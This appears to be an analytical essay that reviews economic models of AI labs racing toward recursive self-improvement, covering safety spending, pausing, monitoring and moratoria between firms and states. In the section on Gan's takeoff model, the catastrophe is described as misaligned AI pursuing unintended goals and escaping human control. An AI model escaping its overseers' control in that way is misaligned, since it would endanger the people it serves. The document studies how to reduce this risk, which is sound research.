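Two labs close to recursive self-improvement could meet most of the conditions for a dangerous race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one and the remaining steps are clear. A model that helps design its successor nearly fits that description. If a small lead speeds up later research, the race would also be more decisive than the original gap suggests. Uncertainty makes the race less decisive. If nobody knows which research idea will lead to recursive self-improvement, a lab that is a month behind may still get there first, and an extra month of alignment work reduces a lab's expected prize only slightly.

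Labs would thus have reason to take fewer precautions as the path became clearer, even if their values and customers stayed the same. In the game where the highest score always wins, two labs that know they are level take no precautions, because the gap between them is zero. If chance also affects who wins, they still take some precautions.

Secrecy about internal models complicates this. If a lab announced how much of its research AI now does, it might discourage a distant competitor but alarm a close one. This is a reason not to publicise capabilities in a tight race, but it applies less to information about safety. In these games, labs are uncertain about one another's capability and cannot bargain. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information has a different role when labs can make agreements, because each can then make its restraint depend on the other's.

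The losing lab could also do damage. If both labs run risky experiments during the race, each one's precautions also protect the other, so each has less reason to take them. When the two labs' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, the safety level each lab chooses in the no-information case can fall by half.

### How many firms race, and with what resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each lab has a fixed capability and chooses only its precautions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has each firm divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

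When the industry's resources are split among more firms, each firm has more rivals to beat and moves part of its share from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster, even though the industry could have kept the same total for safety.

A firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but firms race even above that level, where the expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a disaster would reach a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Miller gave much the same reason for investing in the mine.

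A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to every other firm, while a disaster is worth −100 to every firm. If the chance of disaster is 30 percent, the expected value of winning the race is 70 − 30 = 40. If competition raises the chance to 60 percent, the expected value falls to 40 − 60 = −20, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival wins at that level of risk gets −60, so it would rather win the race itself. A firm with very few competitors could go slowly enough for AGI to be worth building.

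*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker result with a separate model, in which even an enormous loss from catastrophe deters no player from deploying. The loss appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with letting a rival go first. This holds only to the extent that a lab thinks disaster is equally likely whoever goes first. If the lab's own care would make the outcome safer, or if its waiting would lead others to wait, the loss no longer cancels out, and a larger catastrophe gives the lab more reason to hold back.

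In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also lower the risk at the time AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, because firms can then invest in safety as well as speed, but they raise the risk if the number is above that level. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe, even though it would delay AGI and give everyone else longer to prepare.

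They therefore find that consolidation, limits on resources and ways for a firm to commit itself to caution can each help in some circumstances. If a firm convincingly committed itself to a slower and safer course, its competitors would slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. Dziuda favours fewer competitors, with support for those that remain. Like Miller's proposal to let AI firms collude, this could leave a few firms too powerful.

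Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, because rules that bind its rivals ease the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe and still spend billions on racing.

Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. It finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature release, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment without running one themselves. Firms may gain less from holding back near self-improvement, because the experiment would take place inside the rival's laboratory, where others could learn little from it, and by the time they did, the rival might be too far ahead to catch.

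### The cost of safety and the size of the prize

Armstrong and colleagues build the tradeoff between safety and speed into their model by subtracting a lab's safety level from its capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do the same. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety and speed compete for the same resources. All three groups therefore assume a positive alignment tax rather than deriving it.

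Much depends on the size of the tax. Suppose a full set of precautions lowers a lab's score by half a point instead of a whole one. Dividing every score by one half turns this back into the original game with twice the range of capability. For two labs with an enmity of 1, halving the tax when µ is 1 therefore has the same effect as raising µ to 2. The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero if neither lab knows either capability, and from 67 to 42 percent if both labs know both. If the tax were zero or negative, every lab would choose full safety however bitter the rivalry, because precautions would no longer lower its score. The tax may also vary from one precaution to the next. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which contestants choose more safety when the trade-off is curved so that the first precautions reduce performance only a little.

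Armstrong and colleagues also assume the value of winning. They set it at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0, and enmity determines how much a lab loses when a rival succeeds. Their game doesn't represent calendar time, so it cannot show whether a real lead would last long enough to justify the danger. Gan addresses that with a calibrated model of the takeoff period. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) classifies Armstrong and colleagues' game as a static race because the labs choose once and simultaneously, so no lab can watch a rival and stop when it stops.

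The games of Armstrong and Emery-Xu don't include customers, and labs cut precautions to finish first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also trace the pressure to the value of being first. None of these models, by itself, shows customers preferring a less aligned product. They show how labs could end up building one even if every customer would have paid more for a more aligned one, provided that safety slows a lab down and the prize for finishing first is worth more than the lost sales.

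## A model of how fast three labs would go through the takeoff period

Gan's model measures a lead in months, so it can estimate how much competition would speed up the labs. Three equal labs go through the takeoff period, which starts when an AI can automate AI engineering and ends when one beats top experts at virtually everything. Each lab decides what share of its compute to use on finishing sooner. In the main scenario, the labs finish in 18 months if they race and in 69 months if they all follow one rule that serves their joint interest.

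### Capability, safety knowledge and danger

Gan calls the starting allocation, with 50 percent of compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety research, full speed. A lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months even if the lab slows down. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and a lab moves along this scale at the pace

φ × √(*xK*),

where *x* is the share of compute it gives to capability research, *K* is its total compute, and φ is how productive that research is with the help of the lab's current model. Better models speed up research, so φ rises tenfold between the start and the end. The square root means that a lab needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast. A full-speed lab takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and about 3 months to cover the second.

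A lab that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. Gan attributes this risk to misalignment, arguing that a more capable AI is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape control. Part of the risk comes from running an AI of a given capability, and it grows with each month of use. The rest comes from training a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

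Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which multiplies both parts of the hazard by e^(−*S*). At full speed, a lab adds 0.086 to *S* each month, so a year of work cuts every later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay gives this knowledge time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive, but the lab also runs each model for longer. With Gan's main numbers, the first effect is larger.

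The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan puts three quarters of that hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed lab crosses in the last three months of its takeoff period.

### The contest for the prize

If no lab causes a catastrophe, every lab ends the takeoff period with a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a prize, Π, which Gan sets at three times *B*. A lab's chance of winning the prize is

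exp(−κ*T*) / (the sum of exp(−κ*T*) over all the labs),

where *T* is the number of months a lab takes to finish and κ is the decisiveness of the contest. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a month's lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year's lead by about 2.5. Three level labs each have a one-in-three chance, while a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance.

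The contest is fairly mild, since even a lab with a year's lead loses the prize 45 percent of the time, perhaps because customers switch to a newer model. The results therefore don't depend on any lab gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

### When waiting another month is worthwhile

Let *V*, which Gan calls the value of a month, be the amount by which the cumulative hazard *H* falls if every lab takes one month longer to go through the takeoff period. A *V* of 1 percent means that *H* falls by 0.01. A lab's case for waiting depends on which other labs also wait.

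1. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and none loses ground. The only cost is that each receives its payoff a month later, which makes it worth less by the discount rate, *r*. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile if *V* is greater than *r*, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent.

2. If one of *N* labs waits alone, the hazard falls only by that lab's part, *V* / *N*. It still pays the full cost of the delay, *r*.

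3. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize. With three level labs, a month's delay lowers its chance by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3*B*, so the expected loss is 0.05*B*. The lab's total stake is its business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize, or 2*B*, so it loses 2.5 percent of its stake. For any number of labs, the loss is κ(*N* − 1)π / *N*, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Here, π is 3*B* / (3*B* + 3*B*) = 0.5.

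4. Waiting alone is therefore worthwhile if *V* / *N* is greater than *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π / *N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives *V* > *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With Gan's numbers, the racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Of this, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

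Suppose the value of a month is exactly 8.3 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three labs waited a month, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 72.8 percent. If only one lab waited, the chance would fall to about 74.3 percent, and that lab would give up some of its chance of the prize.

Labs that put more of their compute into capability research gain more safety from a month's delay. Gan's figures imply that a month's delay is worth 6.8 percent when labs put 25 percent of their compute into research, 8.3 percent at 50 percent and 8.9 percent at 75 percent. Each lab keeps raising its research share until the value of a month's delay reaches the lab's hurdle. Racing labs reach that point at a research share of 50 percent.

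### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table gives the outcome for three labs under different conditions. The 37-month figure in the second row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
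| Each lab chooses its own speed, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can delay the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent depends on which of the two causes one removes first. If the contest goes first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. If labs first start counting all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as though every benefit of speed, including a better chance of the prize, were three times as large.

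The contest matters less if the takeoff period is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model so that full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4 percent, and the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common one instead of 33 times. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause on average.

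The 69 months is best read as a benchmark, because compute would have to keep doubling for almost six years and end up about 2,900 times as large, while labs spent almost none of it on better models. It is hard to see who would pay for that. The benchmark also requires that no foreign competitor overtake the labs in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. The last row of the table is therefore more realistic for a rule that binds only American labs. In that row, the risk falls by 28 percentage points, which is a large reduction but far less than the 69 points of the ideal case.

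### More labs, open publication and restraint by one lab

With two labs, the racing hurdle falls to 5 percent, and each lab puts 11 percent of its compute into research. With four, the hurdle rises to 10.6 percent, and the labs put all their compute into research except the 5 percent for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. An extra lab adds a rival to beat and reduces the share of the total danger that each lab counts as its own.

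Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race more dangerous, but they divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own compute. Gan's main version assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

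In this model, publishing research slows the labs down. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would advance together and none could gain a lead. A lab that did more research would bring forward the finish for everyone and increase the danger they all faced. It could no longer gain an advantage for itself while others bore most of the risk, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule.

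Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that published its findings three months late would have a three-month lead, and any lab could keep its best ideas to itself. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. The result suggests that secrecy is part of what makes a race worth running, but it only weakly supports releasing powerful models.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, that achieves only 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound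 all three.

If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals might not slow down at all. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times *B* and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, it is worth exactly three times *B*. A lab that hopes to lead by example therefore can't assume that competitive incentives will make others follow, although its example might work in ways the model leaves out, such as by changing what its rivals' staff or governments expect.

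### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is a voluntary agreement on controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) that leaves companies to police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

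The audits could still reduce the risk if they led labs to do more or better safety research. Suppose safety research became one and a half times as productive. If labs kept 50 percent of their compute in capability research, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent. But with less danger left to remove, a month's delay would be worth less, so labs would raise that share to 78 percent. The risk would then fall only to 59 percent, because faster racing would cancel about a third of the benefit.

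Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent has a similar effect. Racing labs increase their research share to 75 percent, and the risk falls by 21 percentage points, to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. The smaller reduction would still be well worth having, but the accord doesn't require labs to spend any particular share of their compute on safety.

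### How much of the result is built in

Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research and then chooses the value of κ that makes this the equilibrium, so the figure is not a prediction of the model. At 50 percent, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, of which discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 points to the contest because nothing else in the model could account for them. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as government pressure, this method would attribute that to the contest too.

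Labs might also hurry because they think the danger is small. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk, the value of a month at 50 percent research would be 0.63 percent. That is below the 0.75 percent hurdle that labs would have even if speed didn't affect the prize, so they would go faster than Gan assumes even without a contest. The same is true for any full-speed risk below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. The chance given a full-speed takeoff should be higher, but many people who run labs may still believe it is below 11.8 percent. So one can't infer from a lab's speed alone that it expects a large prize.

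The outcome is also sensitive to the prize. If κ is halved, racing labs put 8 percent of their compute into research and the risk is 49 percent. If κ is doubled, those figures are 95 percent and 81 percent. Gan can estimate only the product of κ and π from the assumed research share, and so can't distinguish a huge prize that depends little on speed from a smaller one that depends on it heavily.

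The risk figures come from the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and offers them "for the sake of example". It supposes an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and says regulation based on outside risk assessments might reduce that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to calculate how much safety research achieves.

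That last step matters because delay is useful only if labs learn from it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which uses the same takeoff model, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. At three quarters of the assumed productivity, racing labs put 95 percent of their compute into research and the risk rises to 89 percent.

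If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. With κ held at 0.075, labs in Gan's model put 95 percent of their compute into research when the full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, but only 33 percent when it lasts 36 months. The exact research share depends on the assumptions, but labs go faster than a common rule would allow at every takeoff length Gan tests.

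### Customers lose compute, but safety research need not

In the model, labs can allocate compute to customers, but the revenue doesn't count towards a lab's payoff, so four racing labs can devote 95 percent of their compute to research and 5 percent to safety, leaving none for customers. A real lab that did this would soon have trouble paying for its chips. The model therefore shows how strongly a prize could push labs to hurry once sales no longer mattered, but not when the prize would become worth more than sales.

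Gan also fixes each lab's safety share, so a racing lab cannot cut it. Gan notes that labs free to choose would move compute from customers into safety research. A racing lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for research gains nothing by doing slightly more, because the added danger cancels out its better chance of winning the prize. More safety research would still make the lab more likely to survive and collect the prize, and the lab would lose nothing by taking chips from customers.

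In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose only between speed and safety, so if competition makes them put more into speed, they must put less into safety. Gan's labs would face that choice only after taking all the compute they could from customers, and Gan doesn't calculate how they would then divide their compute between the two. Gan's model therefore supports the milder claim that speed comes to matter more and customers less, although Gan partly assumes the latter. It doesn't show that labs would cut their safety budgets.

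Racing could still produce less aligned AI without any such cut. At the assumed rate, labs that finish in 18 months accumulate 1.55 units of safety knowledge, while labs that take 69 months accumulate 5.94. The monthly hazard of running the same final model would be about 80 times as high in the first case. Half of the safety learning at full speed requires only time, not dedicated compute, and a lab can't get more time by taking chips from its customers.

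### Taking compute from customers or from research

In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan asks where a regulator should find more compute for safety research. Customers also lose something when capability research slows, since better models reach them later, but safety knowledge has more time to grow.

Suppose customers can give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If the lab takes all the extra safety compute from those services and keeps the share constant throughout, safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab instead does most of the extra work early, the risk falls to 51 percent. Early work helps more because more of the danger is still ahead, and customers lose less because the models they give up are weaker. Neither plan delays the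 end of the takeoff period. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than another percentage point.

The alignment tax can therefore be lost service instead of lost speed. But the calculation caps capability research at 50 percent and covers only one regulated lab with no aims of its own. In the racing model, labs with more safety research used part of the benefit to go faster.

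Whether customers lose less when safety compute comes from their current share or from capability research depends on how much compute they could use after the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its half. If they could use all of that half at once, slowing capability research would delay a large benefit to them, so it would be better to take the safety compute from their current share. If they couldn't use it, they would lose little from the delay, and capability research should give up some compute too. In the main scenario, the answer changes when customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period.

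The answer also depends on the share of compute that already goes to research. The larger that share, the less delay results from giving up one percentage point of it. Above about 64 percent, capability research is the better place to take compute from, however much customers could use later. Anthropic may be above that level, since its accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, however.

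Gan also infers from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company seems to value chips for research above the revenue they would earn today. Anthropic says there that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". It therefore appears to sell less than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. This is some of the best evidence that a leading lab already puts speed ahead of current sales. But any company that invests in a better product gives up some revenue now to earn more later, so Anthropic could be keeping those chips to serve next year's customers.

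## Models in which rival labs stop, and what prevents it

The main theoretical objection to the claim that labs near self-improvement gain by hurrying is that a catastrophe that ruined every lab would also destroy the prize. Even a lab that cared only about profit might therefore hold back. Static race models leave little room for such restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let each firm stop when it sees its rival stop, and under some conditions this ends the race.

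### How far a race goes when firms can stop

The model has two firms, which develop a technology at the same speed until they decide to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, perhaps because it has broken up its research teams, but it continues to earn money from what it has built. Each firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's improves. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good, so the risk lasts until both have stopped.

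Suppose one firm has already stopped scaling. If the other continues a little longer, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks a disaster that would eliminate them. It continues as long as the percentage gain exceeds the risk of disaster. For a month of scaling that raised profits by 3 percent, it would accept a 2 percent risk but not a 4 percent risk.

Such a firm tolerates a lot of danger because it counts a disaster only as lost profit. If a year of scaling would triple its profit, it would accept a 63 percent chance of disaster, since a 37 percent chance of tripled profit is worth slightly more than its current profit.

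If the hazard eventually overtakes the growth of profits, and each firm can immediately see what the other does, the race ends between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The upper point is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would make no more progress. No belief is more optimistic, because a rival that stands still wins back no customers. If the danger outweighs the gain even then, it also does in every less favourable case.

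In one example, profit depends on a firm's technology and market share, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. With one set of figures, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two evenly matched rivals would stop by about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. If market shares didn't depend on who was ahead, the rivals would stop at about 1.0. So even when rivals eventually stop, competition can lead them to much more dangerous technology than a monopolist would develop.

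The upper limit holds because the firms can observe each other. Suppose both have reached it and one stops. The other sees this immediately and prefers to stop too, because its rival will make no more progress. The first firm knows this in advance, so it expects that stopping will end the danger without it falling further behind.

### From racing regardless to stopping if the rival stops

In the simplest version, every rate is constant. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, its rival's progress lowers that profit at the rate β, and the hazard is λ. The table uses annual rates of 0.5 for α, 0.25 for β and 0.1 for discounting. These match the paper's example if its rates are also annual. The table shows the value of a firm's future profits as a multiple of its current annual profit.

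| What happens | Hazard of 0.45 a year | Hazard of 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 |
| This firm goes on for ever, the other stops | 20 | 1.7 |
| Both go on for ever | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| This firm stops, the other goes on for ever | 1.3 | 0.7 |

When the hazard λ is below α − β, here 0.25, there is no dilemma, because the firms gain more by racing together than by stopping together. Between 0.25 and α, here 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each firm keeps racing whatever its rival does. A hazard of 0.45 falls in this range. Above 0.5 the game becomes a stag hunt, and a firm stops if its rival does. This is the case at a hazard of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster over a full year.

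### Slow detection

In a stag hunt, each firm needs to know that the other has stopped. If that news arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses business in the meantime to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. When the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β) / (*r*α), where *r* is the discount rate, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes a possible outcome.

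With a hazard of 1, that limit is 15 years. It is so long because a firm that races for ever will almost certainly meet disaster, so even a one-in-sixteen chance that its rival will notice in time is worth taking. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 7 years. In these examples, a race continues for ever only if detection is extremely slow.

When delays are shorter, each firm wants to stop second, because it can then keep improving until it hears that its rival has stopped. Both may wait for the other to stop while the technology goes past the upper limit. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay. That could still matter a great deal near self-improvement, since at a hazard of 1 a year, each extra month carries an 8 percent chance of disaster.

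### Doubt about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Such a rival counts as irrational in the model, but a rational lab that believed the hazard was below α would behave the same way.

With a hazard of 1 and an average detection delay of two years, the formulas give three zones of trust.

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | What can happen |
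|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or never stop |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and the chance that two of them race for ever is limited |

In the top zone, a firm would rather stop first than keep racing a rival that seems unlikely to stop. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

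Faster detection of a stop helps a firm that is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But if two firms plan to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, because it loses little by waiting when proof comes quickly.

Suppose each firm puts the chance of a rational rival at 8.3 percent. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the firms can stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, they can no longer do so, and every outcome is a race to disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm by cutting the delay from above 28 months to the middle range, though a large improvement would help.

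The firms in these examples need little trust only because the danger is so great. If the hazard were 0.6 and news took two years to arrive, neither firm would stop unless it thought the chance that its rival was rational was above about 38 percent.

### Labs that can pause and start again

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Two firms can change speed whenever they like, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that they don't control. Both firms face a hazard only when the best AI model is more capable than that knowledge can handle. They can avoid the hazard by pacing, which here means advancing in step with safety knowledge.

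Suppose α and β are still 0.5 and 0.25, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the hazard beyond the safety limit is constant. If that hazard is below 0.125 a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.125 and 0.25, racing at every stage and pacing are both equilibria. Above 0.25, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at every stage is not.

These cut-offs are half as high as in the model where stopping is permanent, because pacing gives up only half the growth. If safety advanced at nine tenths of top speed, the cut-offs would fall to 0.025 and 0.05. Faster alignment research could make rivals more willing to hold back, even without changing how dangerous a reckless lab is.

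A leading lab that slows to match progress in safety has to let its rival catch up, and the two then advance together. The leader will do this only if the best model isn't already too far beyond the safety limit. If it is, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger with no growth in profits, and the leader would rather keep racing.

Restraint is also harder if firms hide their best models, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival sees the result and starts racing too. In this version of the model, with a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.2, firms can sustain pacing if the hidden period lasts up to about four and a half years. The limit falls to 14 months at a hazard of 0.15, and to less than 3 months at 0.13.

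Real labs could probably tolerate less secrecy than the model suggests. In the model, a hidden system doesn't speed up research, and it earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner releases it. But a real lab could use a hidden system to build the next one, gaining a growing lead and creating much of the danger before anyone else knew.

### Why another model has rivals move early

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes to the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Two players are close to AGI, and each must choose between deploying first and letting the other do so. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI and *S* the share of it that goes to whoever comes second. The first player pays a cost, *I*, to deploy. The system is safe with probability *q*, and a disaster costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

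- for the first to deploy, (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- for the second, *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Going first is better once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*). But the first player expects to gain from deployment only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*). The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose.

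Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000, *q* is 80 percent and the second player gets nothing. A player will then deploy as soon as AGI is worth 12.5, although it would have to be worth 262.5 to justify the danger. Doubling *D*, the harm from a disaster, would raise the second threshold to 512.5 and leave the first unchanged, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival may also stop when one lab holds back, so restraint can remove the danger, whereas in the suicide-region paper the rival deploys anyway and restraint achieves nothing. The suicide-region paper contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. It attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND players decide before a race begins.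 But a race already under way can still stop if the participants can respond to each other, so timing alone doesn't determine whether rivals stop.

The theories also differ in what the loser gets. A firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* keeps its business, although a rival may erode it. In the suicide-region model, the second player normally gets almost nothing. If it got 40 percent of the value, the players would wait until AGI was worth 62.5, and if it got half, neither would have any reason to rush. An agreement to share the prize could therefore slow the race, even though fear of disaster cannot.

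The cancellation also fails if players think that some of them are safer than others, and this can make them hurry more. If a lab thinks it has an 80 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 70 percent chance, it gains an extra 100 from going first when *D* is 1,000. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. Both labs will hurry if each thinks it is the safer one.

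Monitoring has mixed effects in this model too. The leader could wait if it had proof that its rival was far behind, but a rival with proof that the leader was almost ready might be provoked into deploying an unsafe system before it lost everything.

### A moratorium between states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes full precautions. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. A pausing state can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban.

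Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, so that *W* is 1. With little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The formulas then give these payoffs:

| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
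| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| This state pauses, the other races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

If a catastrophe is less than about 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state races whatever the other does. Between about 1.59 and 8.86 times, each will pause if the other does, and above that, each pauses regardless. If the loser kept 30 percent of what the winner gets, these thresholds would fall to about 0.81 and 5.91, so a milder defeat makes restraint easier.

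Unequal states may choose differently. If one is far enough ahead to win 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause even when *C* is 1. The laggard will race as long as *C* is below about 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent.

A small shareholder who thought like Miller's investors would set *C* at 0, because a catastrophe would leave them no worse off financially than losing the race. With *C* at 0, the game between states is a prisoner's dilemma, so restraint in this model depends on decision-makers who value survival for its own sake.

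Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who favour racing. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, its project threatens its rivals' survival. The leader gains little if rivals can steal the research, and rivals have a reason to attack if they can't. Such an advantage would probably also require very rapid progress, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled system could give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own government.

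Under these conditions, they argue, states would rather hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if only it defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if only its rival defects. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing so. Verification needn't be perfect when the benefits of mutual restraint are that large. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be at least one in two.

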